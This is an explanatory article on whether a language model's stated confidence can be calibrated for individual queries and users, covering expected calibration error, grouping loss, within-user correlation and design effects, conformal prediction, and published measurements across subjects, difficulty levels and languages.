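# Individual calibration: can a model's confidence be right for each input and each user?

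## What calibration promises, and over which queries

A weather forecaster is calibrated if rain falls on about 60% of the days with a 60% forecast, and likewise for every other percentage. Researchers now apply the same test to language models, which can give a probability that each answer is correct. Some studies compute this probability from the model's internal scores for the possible answers, and others prompt the model for a percentage. In both cases, the purpose is to show users which answers to check first, such as one marked 55% before one marked 95%.

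But a frequency is defined only over many cases. Someone who asks a model one question about a drug dose wants to know how far to trust that answer, and a programmer who sends fifty questions about one software library wants to know how far to trust those fifty answers. An average over millions of other people's questions doesn't directly help either of them. The strongest guarantee they could ask for is individual calibration, which means that the confidence is right for each input separately. Much of the research is about how close a forecaster can get to that ideal and how much data it takes.

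### Average calibration and how to measure it

Let x stand for a query, h(x) for the model's confidence in its answer to x, and Y for correctness, so that Y = 1 if the answer is right and Y = 0 if it is wrong. A capital X stands for a query picked at random from some collection. Average calibration is the condition

E[Y | h(X) = p] = p, for every p that the model states.

The left-hand side is the share of right answers among the queries the model answers with confidence p. Suppose a model answers 100 queries, 50 with 90% confidence and 50 with 60%. It is calibrated on these queries if it gets 45 of the first 50 right and 30 of the second 50.

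Now suppose it gets 40 and 33 right instead. Accuracy is then 80% where the model's confidence was 90%, and 66% where it was 60%. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average absolute gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the share of queries at each confidence level. Here it is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.08. In general, ECE = E[ |E[Y | h(X)] − h(X)| ].

Real models produce many different confidence values, so researchers sort answers into bins of similar confidence and compare mean confidence with accuracy in each bin. This method is crude. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, give an example with two queries, one that the model always gets wrong and one that it always gets right. Confidence of 0.5 on both gives an ECE of zero. Confidence of 0.499 on the first and 0.501 on the second gives an ECE of 0.499, although each confidence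 has changed by only 0.001. With bins, the result is either zero or 0.499, depending on whether the number of bins is odd or even. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, prove that the binned ECE never exceeds the true ECE and can be far below it, so a small binned error doesn't guarantee a small true error.

Average calibration mainly lets a user act on a forecast as if it were the true probability. Gopalan and Hu use the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella, with a loss of 0.1 for carrying it on a dry day and 0.9 for leaving it at home on a wet one. Someone who knew the true chance of rain would carry it whenever that chance was at least 10%. If the forecast is calibrated, the same 10% rule is the best one for anyone relying on the forecast alone. But two calibrated forecasters can give 60% and 30% for the same day, because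 they group that day with different sets of other days. Average calibration therefore does not determine the right number for any one case.

### The collection behind the number

The expectation in the formula is taken over X, which is drawn from the query distribution, meaning a collection of queries and how often each occurs. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that ECE depends on this distribution even though the usual notation omits it. A claim that a model is well calibrated is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the queries.

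The choice of test questions can greatly change a model's measured calibration. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, built a benchmark of 2,500 very hard academic questions and rejected any question that leading models of the time could answer correctly. Every model they tested had a calibration error above 70%. They used root-mean-square error, which weights large gaps more heavily. Rejecting the questions that models answered correctly would produce some of this error even for a well-calibrated model. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence on each of 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. On the 200 it missed, its confidence is still 80% but its accuracy is zero, so it is overconfident by 80 points.

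The filter only partly explains the calibration errors, since a model that could recognise the hard questions would have lowered its confidence on them. Newer models have lower errors. The public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, listed errors between 20 and 51 in late 2026 for five of the six highest-scoring models, whose accuracies ran from about 44% to 55%. Some of the improvement is probably real, and some may arise because the filter selected questions that older models got wrong.

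Calibration differs between ordinary test sets too, so a user who asks mostly one kind of question gets the model's calibration for that kind. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that with RLCR, a method of training models to give better confidence, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 23.0, 29.1 and 52.4 points on three of the harder benchmarks. A model can also be overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), one model was severely overconfident on spatial and word-lookup questions and slightly underconfident on questions whose answers nobody could know. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found models that were overconfident overall but gave 80.5% confidence on an easy set where they were right 92.0% of the time.

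### From average to individual

*Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) explains that for a yes/no outcome such as Y, average calibration is the strongest condition that involves only the confidence and the outcome. Any stronger condition must also use another fact about the query, and the stronger notions differ in which fact they use.

- Average calibration: E[Y | h(X) = p] = p. Among all queries answered with confidence p, a share p of the answers is right.
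- Group calibration: E[Y | h(X) = p, X in S] = p, for each group S on a list. The same holds separately within each listed group, such as legal questions or questions in Arabic.
- User-level calibration: E[Y | h(X) = p, U = u] = p, for each user u, where U is the sender of the query. Among one user's queries answered with confidence p, a share p of the answers is right.
- Local calibration: E[(h(X′) − Y′) · k(x, X′) | h(X′) = h(x)] = 0, for each query x. Here X′ is another random query, Y′ is the correctness of its answer, and k is a kernel, a function that gives more weight to queries more similar to x; over- and underconfidence must cancel out in the neighbourhood of every query.
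- Individual calibration: h(x) = P(Y = 1 | x), for each query x. The confidence equals the true chance of a right answer to that very query.

User-level calibration is group calibration with one group per user, so there are very many groups, most of them small. Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020), in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, note that methods for group calibration do not apply when the groups are unknown or hard to compute from the input. This is a problem for user-level calibration because the text of a query rarely identifies its sender. Multicalibration, which requires calibration within a large family of possibly overlapping groups, has the same limit because it covers only groups that an algorithm can compute from the input. Zhao and colleagues also define a stricter form of group calibration, adversarial group calibration, which must hold for every subset of inputs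 above some minimum share of the distribution.

Local calibration has no fixed place in the order because its place depends on the kernel. *Local Calibration* (Luo, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2021) shows that a kernel that treats all queries as equally similar gives average calibration. A kernel equal to 1 within a group and 0 outside it gives group calibration. As the kernel narrows towards a single query, the condition approaches individual calibration.

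A model that is calibrated for every user is also calibrated on average, since if answers given with confidence p are right a fraction p of the time for each user, they are right a fraction p of the time overall. The converse is false, because the model can be overconfident for one user and underconfident for another, and the errors can cancel. Individual calibration implies all the other kinds, but it implies calibration for each user only if x contains everything about the user that affects whether the answer is right. If two people type the same ambiguous question and mean different things by it, a single confidence can match the average accuracy on that query and still be wrong for both of them.

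Papers often use different names for the same calibration conditions. Resin and colleagues list several of these names, and what some papers call "perfect calibration" others call "confidence calibration" or "top-label calibration". None of these terms means individual calibration.

### Why individual calibration leaves no slack

A deterministic forecaster always gives the same confidence, h(x), for the same query x. The long-run share of right answers to x is q(x) = P(Y = 1 | x). Average calibration requires only that the mean of q(X) be p across all queries given confidence p. If half of a set of queries have q = 0.9 and the other half have q = 0.5, a confidence of 0.7 on all of them meets this requirement. Individual calibration requires h(x) = q(x) for every x.

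To be individually calibrated, the forecaster must therefore output the true probability for every input. Zhao and colleagues make the corresponding point for forecasts of a numerical quantity, where the forecaster must output the entire true distribution. They also show that randomised forecasts can meet a weaker version of the condition.

The meaning of q(x) is somewhat unclear. Luo and colleagues observe that most datasets contain each input only once, which makes the chance of error on a single input impossible to estimate and perhaps to define. If a question has one fixed answer and the model always gives the same reply, then Y is fixed and q(x) is either 0 or 1. An individually calibrated confidence would then always be 0% or 100%, revealing whether each reply is correct. Intermediate values make sense when the model samples its replies at random, or when x omits relevant information.

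Individual calibration holds under any change in the mix of queries, as long as whoever selects them does so without looking at the outcomes. This makes it especially valuable to a user who asks a narrow range of queries. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues stress that forecasters calibrated only on average lose their guarantee when the input distribution shifts.

### Sharpness and the constant forecaster

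Suppose a model answers 70% of one user's queries correctly, and a forecaster assigns 70% confidence to every answer that user receives. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated for that user but useless for deciding which answers to check, because they all get the same confidence. More generally, a forecaster that always outputs the overall accuracy has zero calibration error, and so does one that outputs q(x) exactly.

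The two differ in sharpness. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) describes sharpness as how concentrated the forecasts are, which depends on the forecasts alone, whereas calibration concerns forecasts and outcomes together. Confidence in an answer is sharp when it is close to 0 or 1. The usual advice, which goes back to the statistician Tilmann Gneiting and colleagues in 2007, is to maximise sharpness subject to calibration.

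The Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness, supports this advice. Lower scores are better. A calibrated forecaster with overall accuracy a scores a(1 − a) − Var(h(X)), so at a given accuracy it can improve only by spreading out its confidences. The constant forecaster at 70% scores 0.21, while a calibrated forecaster that gives 90% on half the queries and 50% on the other half scores 0.17. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) shows that, in general, minimising loss among calibrated forecasts is equivalent to maximising sharpness.

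Near-constant forecasters occur in practice. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, Mariya (2026) tested Jais, an Arabic-centred language model, on Arabic medical questions. Jais answered 31% of them correctly. Rescaling its confidence with a single parameter cut the ECE from about 0.31 to 0.04, but 98% of the rescaled confidences fell into two neighbouring bins not far above chance level. The model's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, was 0.58, compared with 0.50 for random scores.

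A model can also be badly calibrated but informative. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) compared a model's stated chances of settling 87 open mathematical conjectures with its results. The mean stated chance was 62%, but the model settled only 10% of the conjectures, which is very poor calibration. Its AUROC was 0.71, so its inflated estimates would still have been more useful to a mathematician deciding where to spend effort than a flat 10% for every conjecture.

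Low calibration error is not evidence of accuracy. As *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes, a model that is always wrong and always gives 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero.

### Conformal prediction and coverage

Several results about individual inputs concern sets of answers instead of confidences. Conformal prediction outputs a set C(x) that contains the true answer with a chosen probability, say 90%. It needs a score for how badly a candidate answer fits a query, such as one minus the model's probability for that answer. Given 99 past queries with known answers, the method scores the true answer to each and uses the 90th smallest score as a threshold. For a new query, C(x) contains every candidate that scores no higher than this threshold. If the 100 queries are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution, the new query's true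 answer is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so it falls within the threshold at least 90% of the time. The argument assumes nothing about the model, or about the data's distribution beyond exchangeability, so Angelopoulos and colleagues call the approach distribution-free.

The guarantee is for marginal coverage, P(true answer in C(X)) ≥ 0.9, which is an average over queries. Coverage of 95% on four fifths of the queries and 70% on the rest still averages 90%. Conditional coverage would require P(true answer in C(x) | X = x) ≥ 0.9 for each x. Conditional and marginal coverage differ roughly as individual and average calibration do. Sets can also reach the target without being informative. A procedure that returns every possible answer nine times out of ten, and an empty set otherwise, has 90% coverage for every query. In Mariya's tests coverage came within 0.006 of the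 target in all 24 settings, but the 90% sets for Jais on Arabic questions contained 89% of the options on average, about as many as randomly chosen sets would need for the same coverage. The guarantee also assumes exchangeability. Past queries from the general public are not exchangeable with those of somebody who asks only about tax law, so the 90% need not hold for that person.

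## How confidence that is right on average can be wrong for one user

Confidence that is calibrated on average can be wrong for someone who asks only about tax law, just as conformal coverage can, because errors on that person's queries can cancel against errors on other people's. Simple algebra relates how large these errors can be to how strongly the model's right and wrong answers cluster by user.

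### How the gaps cancel

Take all the queries that a model answers with confidence p. Let w_u be the share of them that user u sends, and let a_u be the model's accuracy on that share. The overall accuracy at this confidence is the weighted sum of the users' accuracies, so average calibration is the condition

Σ w_u · a_u = p.

The weights add up to 1, so subtracting p from both sides gives

Σ w_u · (a_u − p) = 0.

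The term in brackets is user u's gap at confidence p, which is negative if the model is overconfident for that user and positive if it is underconfident. Average calibration requires the weighted gaps to sum to zero at every p, but it doesn't require any of them to be small. Suppose 1,000 users each send the same number of queries that get 90% confidence, and the model is wrong every time for one of them. Overall accuracy is still 90% if the model is right about 90.09% of the time for each of the other 999 users, who wouldn't notice the difference.

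Calibration on average limits how many users can have a large gap between confidence and accuracy. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so at 90% confidence no user can contribute more than 10 points of underconfidence to offset overconfidence for others. If the model is right only half the time for some users, they can send at most a fifth of the queries answered at 90% confidence, since 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9. In general, users with accuracy a or lower can send at most a share (1 − p)/(1 − a) of the queries at confidence p. At 99% confidence, the limit for users with 50% accuracy is 2%. When confidence is high, calibration on average therefore gives most users some protection from overconfidence, but it doesn't guarantee that protection to any particular user.

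The average also weights users by how many queries they send. Suppose 1% of users send half of the queries that the model answers with 90% confidence, and that the model is right 95% of the time for them and 85% of the time for everyone else. Its 90% confidence is then right on average but too high for 99% of users.

In *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024) write the query distribution as the same kind of weighted sum, with subjects in place of users. Overconfidence in mathematics can then cancel underconfidence in history on average, but they note that users rarely ask about a broad mixture of subjects at once.

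Cancellation also explains why calibration error is usually lower on pooled data. The absolute value of a weighted sum of gaps is never larger than the weighted sum of their absolute values, so the pooled ECE can't exceed the average of the users' own ECEs. The same holds however the queries are divided. For *Zuse* (2026), a model for European languages, the average error within each test source was more than twice the pooled error. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports a model with an ECE of 0.045 on Portuguese requests overall and 0.312 on those about dates and times. Chance inflates the measured ECE of small groups, so some of these differences can be noise.

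### Two users who see the same confidence

*QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four equally frequent question-answer pairs, each with confidence 0.8. The true chances of a right answer are 0.6 and 0.7 for the first two pairs, and 0.9 and 1.0 for the other two. The average is 0.8, so the model is perfectly calibrated. But a user who asks only the first two questions gets an accuracy of 0.65, and a user who asks only the other two gets 0.95.

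Suppose both users check any answer with less than a 75% chance of being right. Neither user checks anything, although the first should check every answer. Lowering the confidence to 0.65 for everyone would fix this, but it would leave the second user with a 30-point gap and a lot of needless checking. Any correction based only on the confidence has this problem, because it gives both users the same number. Manggala and colleagues therefore recalibrate separately within groups of similar question-answer pairs.

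Even on average, the confidence is right only for this mix of queries. If the second user sends three quarters of them, overall accuracy rises to 87.5%.

Manggala and colleagues also illustrate the problem with actual questions. One user asks about countries and receives two wrong answers, that Toronto is on Central European Time and that Hungary's currency is the lira. Another asks about politics and receives two right answers. The model gives 80% confidence each time, so the calibration error is 0.8 for the first user and 0.2 for the second. They report the average of these two errors, 0.5. Pooling the four answers would give an error of only 0.3, because half of them are right and the model's underconfidence for the second user offsets part of its overconfidence for the first.

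Average calibration misses what statisticians call the grouping loss. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) studies this loss, which for the Brier score is the variance of the true probabilities among cases with the same confidence. A forecaster's total Brier score is the sum of the grouping loss, the calibration loss, which is zero for a calibrated forecaster, and a loss from randomness that no forecaster can avoid.

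Nobody can compute the grouping loss directly, because the true probabilities are unknown. But Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that it is the sum of the variance between regions of the data and the variance within them, and the first part can be estimated. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applies this approach to language models. If each user's queries form one region, the variance between regions is the variance of the users' accuracies. In the four-question example, the grouping loss is 0.025, with 0.0225 between the two users and 0.0025 within them. User-level calibration would therefore remove 90% of the loss, and only individual calibration would remove the rest.

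### From correlation to the spread between users

A model with millions of users has too many gaps to list, but their typical size follows from the within-user correlation, r. This is the correlation between the outcomes (right or wrong) of two answers that the same user receives with the same confidence p.

Assume that each user's outcomes at confidence p are exchangeable, so their order carries no information, and that the sequence could continue indefinitely. By de Finetti's theorem, each user can then be described by an accuracy A, which varies from user to user. Each answer to that user is right with probability A, independently of the others. The variance of A can be derived in four steps, with users weighted by the number of queries they send at this confidence.

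1. The model is calibrated on average, so the mean of A is p.
2. Given A, two answers to the same user are both right with probability A². The covariance of the two outcomes is therefore E[A²] − p², which is the variance of A.
3. Each outcome is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p).
4. The correlation r is the covariance divided by the variance, so r = Var(A) / (p(1 − p)).

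Rearranging the last line gives

Var(A) = r · p(1 − p).

The same relation is standard in epidemiology, where infections cluster in households and villages. In *Can the buck always be passed to the highest level of clustering?*, Bottomley, Kirby and colleagues (2016) define the intra-cluster correlation and use it to derive the ratio of the variance of cluster means to the total variance.

If r is 0, every user's accuracy is p, so the model is calibrated for each user at that confidence. If r is 1, the model is either always right or always wrong for a given user. A model with 90% confidence could then be right every time for 90% of its users and wrong every time for the other 10%, and still be calibrated on average.

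For p = 0.9 and r = 0.2, the variance is 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.018, and the standard deviation is 0.134. So even when a model is perfectly calibrated, the accuracy a user gets typically differs from the stated 90% by about 13 percentage points. Accuracy can't rise far above 90%, so the differences are lopsided. If users' accuracies follow a beta distribution, a common choice for proportions that vary, about 67% of users get an accuracy above 90%, and the model is slightly underconfident for them. But 17% get less than 80%, and 9% get less than 70%, so the model is badly overconfident for a minority.

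Because of the square root, even a weak correlation produces sizeable gaps. In the example with accuracies of 0.65 and 0.95, the variance between users is 0.0225 and p(1 − p) is 0.16, so r is only 0.14.

The quantity r compares only answers with the same confidence, because users can differ in accuracy even when the model is calibrated for each of them. Suppose the model answers one user's easy questions with 90% confidence and 90% accuracy, and another user's hard questions with 60% confidence and 60% accuracy. The first user gets a larger share of right answers, but the model is calibrated for both. Difficulty creates a gap only when the model's confidence doesn't fall along with its accuracy.

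The r in the formula above must be the correlation between the observed outcomes. *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials* warns that some statistical software instead reports a correlation on an unobserved continuous scale when it fits a logistic model.

### What a user sees over fifty queries

Suppose a user sends n queries, the model gives each answer confidence p, and the user works out the share of answers that are right. If the outcomes were independent, this share would have variance p(1 − p)/n. A correlation of r between outcomes adds a covariance for every pair of answers, which multiplies the variance by 1 + (n − 1)r. Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect.

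With n = 50, p = 0.9 and r = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8. The variance rises from 0.0018 to 0.0194, and the standard error rises from about 4 points to about 14. If a user expects 45 right answers and gets 38, the result is only one standard error below expectation. If the outcomes were independent, the same result would be more than three standard errors below, and the user would have good reason to think something was wrong with the model.

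The effective sample size is the number of independent queries that would give the same standard error. It equals n divided by the design effect. With n = 50 and r = 0.2, that is 50/(1 + 49r) = 50/10.8, or about 4.6. As n grows, it approaches 1/r, so even a million queries from one person give no more precision than five queries from five different people. The following figures are for 90% confidence and 50 queries.

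| Within-user correlation r | Standard deviation of users' true accuracies (points) | Standard error of observed accuracy (points) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.2 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 33.6 |
| 0.05 | 6.7 | 7.9 | 14.5 |
| 0.1 | 9.5 | 10.3 | 8.5 |
| 0.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 21.2 | 21.4 | 2.0 |

The small effective sample size means that one user's fifty queries are weak evidence about the average accuracy over all users, and that this average is a poor guide to what one user will see. The queries are still informative about the model's accuracy for that user. With r = 0.2, about 93% of the variance in observed accuracy comes from real differences between users, and 7% comes from chance within each user's fifty answers. So the user with 38 right answers should attribute the shortfall mostly to a lower true accuracy, provided they can find out which answers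 were right.

Correlation also misleads people who evaluate models. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) simulated a text classifier whose accuracy depended on who wrote the text, with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 10 points across 2,000 people. By the formula above, r is about 0.11. With around three texts per person, a resampling method that treated all texts as independent gave 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only about 92% of the time. With around thirty texts per person, the intervals contained it even less often.

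A value of 0.2 is plausible for language models, but the best available evidence is indirect. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, used results from Anthropic's models to compare standard errors that account for related questions with standard errors that ignore the relationship. The ratio of the first to the second was 3.05 on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions in 588 clusters of related questions. It was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. Squaring each ratio gives the design effect, which implies correlations of roughly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 if the clusters within each test are of equal size.

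These clusters are passages and translated problems, not users, and the calculation doesn't hold confidence fixed. If a model were less confident about difficult passages, its answers with the same confidence would be less correlated. Clustering can also be very weak. Bottomley and colleagues cite a survey of primary care studies that found a median intra-cluster correlation of 0.01. A user who sends fifty questions about one contract probably resembles a DROP passage more closely than a user who asks about whatever comes up that day does.

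### Correlation that lasts and correlation that passes

Some causes of correlation persist across a user's queries. A tax lawyer keeps asking about tax law, a Portuguese speaker keeps writing in Portuguese, and a researcher keeps asking questions at the edge of what the model knows. If the model is overconfident on such queries, sending more of them won't bring its accuracy for that user closer to its stated confidence. The gap changes only if the user's habits or the model change.

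Other causes last for only one conversation. If the model makes an early mistake and builds on it, several answers in that conversation will be wrong, but the mistake won't carry over to the next conversation. Two answers from the same conversation are then more strongly correlated than two from different conversations with the same user. Medical statisticians make a similar distinction in trials that randomise whole clinics or villages and observe them repeatedly. *The staircase cluster randomised trial design* defines one correlation for patients in the same cluster and period, and another, usually smaller, for patients in the same cluster but different periods.

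To see how this plays out, let L be the variance of users' long-run accuracies, and let S be the variance of accuracy between one user's conversations. Over m conversations with k queries each, the observed accuracy has variance

L + S/m + (p(1 − p) − L − S)/(mk).

More conversations shrink the second and third terms but not L. If p = 0.9 and the correlation within each conversation is 0.2, then L + S = 0.018. After one conversation of fifty queries, the standard error is about 14 points regardless of how the 0.018 is split between L and S. After ten such conversations, it is 13.5 points if all the correlation is lasting, 10.0 points if half of it is, and 4.4 points if none of it is.

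User-level calibration concerns only L, because it averages over all of a user's queries. If all the correlation is passing, the model is calibrated for every user in the long run, but its accuracy within a single conversation can easily differ from its confidence by 14 points. Long-run calibration does little to help somebody who asks fifty questions about a medical condition in one conversation and acts on the answers.

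Models do carry errors forward. In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split problems into pieces so that a simulated user revealed the conditions one at a time, or first gave wrong conditions and then corrected them. They used another model, GPT-4o, to find the cause of each wrong final answer, and it traced 70–90% of them to earlier responses in the conversation. This share is probably too high for conversations in general, because they used only problems that the tested model solved more than 70% of the time when it received all the information at once, which excludes many errors due to difficulty alone.

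The effect may be weaker in models that reason before answering. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models that didn't reason first made more errors after seeing their own earlier ones, and that larger models were more susceptible. But when the Qwen3 models had thinking mode on, their accuracy at the hundredth turn was stable regardless of how many earlier answers were wrong.

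Reasoning may help less when the model has misunderstood the user, because every later step can be sound and still rest on a false premise. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a flight that leaves no earlier than 6 p.m. The assistant takes this to mean before 6 p.m., so every flight it proposes is wrong. Its confidence in these proposals would be calibrated only if it allowed for the chance that it had misread the request.

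Morosini and colleagues point out that starting a new conversation removes the misreading but also everything the assistant had understood correctly, and that the same mistake can happen again. Their method instead estimates which earlier interpretation is most likely to be wrong, then drops it or asks the user to confirm it. After a failed first proposal, this method needed 46–79% fewer additional turns to reach the right answer than the best alternative they tested.

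## What has been measured on narrow sets of queries

Most evidence on narrow queries comes from subsets of test questions that share a subject, difficulty, language or style of wording. Someone who asks only about virology, or writes only in Swahili, gets roughly the model's calibration on the matching subset.

### Subjects

In 2024, Li and colleagues measured the ECE of LLaMA-65B, an early model from Meta, on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The ECE was lower on all the questions together than on most single subjects. In one example, the ECE was 0.02 on a mixture of five subjects but higher on each of the five separately. The highest was about 0.07, on virology.

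Correcting a model's confidence on pooled questions doesn't reliably improve its calibration on narrower sets. Li and colleagues built 2,000 test slices by mixing subjects at random in varying proportions. A correction fitted to all the subjects together raised the average expected calibration error of PaLM2-Large, a Google model, from 0.063 to 0.082 on these slices. On XNLI, a test in 15 languages of whether one sentence implies another, the pooled correction lowered the average error from 0.059 to 0.049. Li and colleagues used the pooled correction as a baseline for their own method, a recalibrator that adapts to each slice.

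Later studies also found that calibration differs between subjects. *I-CALM* (2026) tested GPT-4o mini on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and found that calibration errors were similar in most disciplines but notably larger in law and engineering. In clinical question answering, *Mind the Gap* (2025) found substantial differences between medical specialties, so a figure for medicine as a whole may not hold for a cardiologist's questions. A figure for a single subject can also hide groups of overconfident answers, as *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) found in six MMLU subjects.

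The kind of material a user sends can affect calibration as much as its subject does. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested language models as content moderators. Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on benign ones, many of which it wrongly flagged. Its pooled ECE was 0.368, far from the value for either group. Moderators of a forum where nearly every post is harmless would get an ECE close to 0.730. Even a model that is calibrated on average can be expected to show some error of this kind, because the items are grouped by their correct answers, which the model doesn't know.

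### Small samples inflate ECE

Some of the difference between single subjects and pooled questions is an artefact of sample size. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers with 80% confidence, it gets eight right on average, but often seven or nine. The absolute gap between its accuracy and confidence averages about 10 points, compared with about 3 points for 100 answers and 1 point for 1,000. ECE is an average of absolute gaps, so these chance errors can't cancel. A subject with 100 questions spread evenly over ten bins will typically have an ECE near 0.1 even if the model is perfectly calibrated on it.

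Pooling questions across subjects puts far more answers in each bin, so the pooled ECE would be lower than the ECE for single subjects even if the model were equally well calibrated on every subject.

*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) shows that the usual estimator overstates the binned calibration error, especially with many bins or few samples, and that the size of this bias can differ between models. It proposes subtracting an estimate of the bias. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), tests based on the uncorrected estimator reject well-calibrated models too often, and the corrected estimate can be slightly below zero.

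The inflation matters most when the true error is small. If a model is really 40 points overconfident in a bin, chance makes the measured gap too small about as often as too large. The inflation therefore can't explain an ECE of 0.730, but it could explain much of the difference between 0.02 and 0.07.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that small samples make some of their MMLU curves jagged, and they report the same pattern on XNLI, where the slices are larger. *Safety-Flag* uses pooled ECE as its main measure because ECE is biased upward in small cells. *I-CALM* gives 95% confidence intervals, which show how noisy the estimates are but don't remove the bias. Reporting average confidence minus accuracy would avoid the upward bias, but it lets overconfidence at one confidence level cancel underconfidence at another.

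### Difficulty

The preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* largely avoids the sampling problem with a test called LifeEval. Each question gives a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the person's age at death and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the true chance for any guess, so this is a rare case in which q(x), the true chance of a right answer to one particular query, is known. The researchers could therefore compare the model's confidence with q(x) instead of a single right or wrong outcome.

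With a margin of one year, the eleven models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the true chance of being right was 9.6%. With a margin of twenty years, they were underconfident, as described earlier. The researchers defined difficulty by the best chance any guess could have of being right, so the difference doesn't come from selecting questions the models happened to get wrong.

The confidence of models that reason before answering followed difficulty far more closely than that of the other models. The correlation between stated confidence and true chance of success averaged 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the other six. The reasoning models' guesses were only slightly better, with an average chance of success of 54.2% compared with 52.8%. Claude Haiku 3 was at one extreme, with overconfidence that rose almost one for one with difficulty, which means that its confidence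 barely responded to difficulty. All eleven models date from 2025 or earlier.

The study attributes the pattern to confidence being only a noisy signal of accuracy, an explanation psychologists also give for the same pattern in people. If confidence falls less than accuracy as questions get harder, a model becomes more overconfident. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) describes models whose confidence barely followed their accuracy. The models recommended items and stated their confidence, and the researchers checked whether the items existed in the catalogue. Average confidence stayed between 67% and 86% in all twelve combinations of model and catalogue, while accuracy varied widely between catalogues. The models were underconfident in seven combinations and overconfident in five, depending mainly on the catalogue.

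A user of such a model could therefore work out from the difficulty of their own queries whether it is underconfident or overconfident. It would probably be underconfident for a student checking basic facts and overconfident for a researcher asking about unsettled points.

In small models, calibration can differ greatly between sets of queries. *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (2026) tested five open models on six benchmarks. Average ECE rose from 0.110 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to 0.215 on MMLU and 0.632 on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. Qwen3-4B, the best calibrated of the five overall, had an ECE of 0.018 on GSM8K. A pupil would have had much more reason to trust a model's confidence than a competition entrant using the same model. The AIME has few questions, which adds noise, but not enough to explain a difference this large.

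### Language

Many people ask all their questions in one language. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) compared English with 16 African languages on AfriMMLU, a set of 500 MMLU questions and their professional translations. Across seven open models, accuracy in the African languages was half that in English, and ECE was 0.19 higher. Confidence was also much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.60 compared with 0.82 in English.

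This gap has two possible causes. A model's confidence may be worse in Wolof than in English even on equally hard questions. Or the questions may be harder for the model in Wolof, and its confidence may be poor on hard questions in any language. Grimbly made two comparisons to find out how much of the gap is due to difficulty.

One comparison kept only the hardest English questions, ranked by the errors of 5,226 other models, until accuracy in English fell to the level of the African languages. The AUROC gap nearly disappeared, and the ECE gap reversed, leaving ECE 0.09 lower in the African languages than in English. Difficulty explains the whole gap on this comparison, but selecting questions this way makes English calibration look worse, because questions that thousands of models get wrong probably include many on which models share a misconception and are confidently wrong. The filter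 for *Humanity's Last Exam* had much the same effect on the models tested on it.

The other comparison grouped questions by their difficulty in English and compared the languages within each group. Between 54% and 91% of the AUROC gap remained, depending on how Grimbly scored difficulty and weighted the groups. Even the remaining gap may not come from worse confidence, since a question that is easy for a model in English can be hard for it in Wolof, and accuracy in the African languages was still lower in almost every group.

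*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) tested 23 open models in English, French, German, Italian, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese. English had the lowest ECE, although its lead over French was not statistically significant. A regression predicted ECE from the language, the model and the method of obtaining confidence. Adding accuracy as a predictor explained another 13 percentage points of the variance, but language remained significant, so lower accuracy explains only part of the gap between these languages.

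Both studies address the problem of small samples. Grimbly used bins with equal numbers of answers, because equal-width bins give biased results when samples are small or confidence is concentrated. Terranova and colleagues warn that the jagged calibration curves for German, Hindi and Chinese result largely from nearly empty bins, and they also present smoothed curves.

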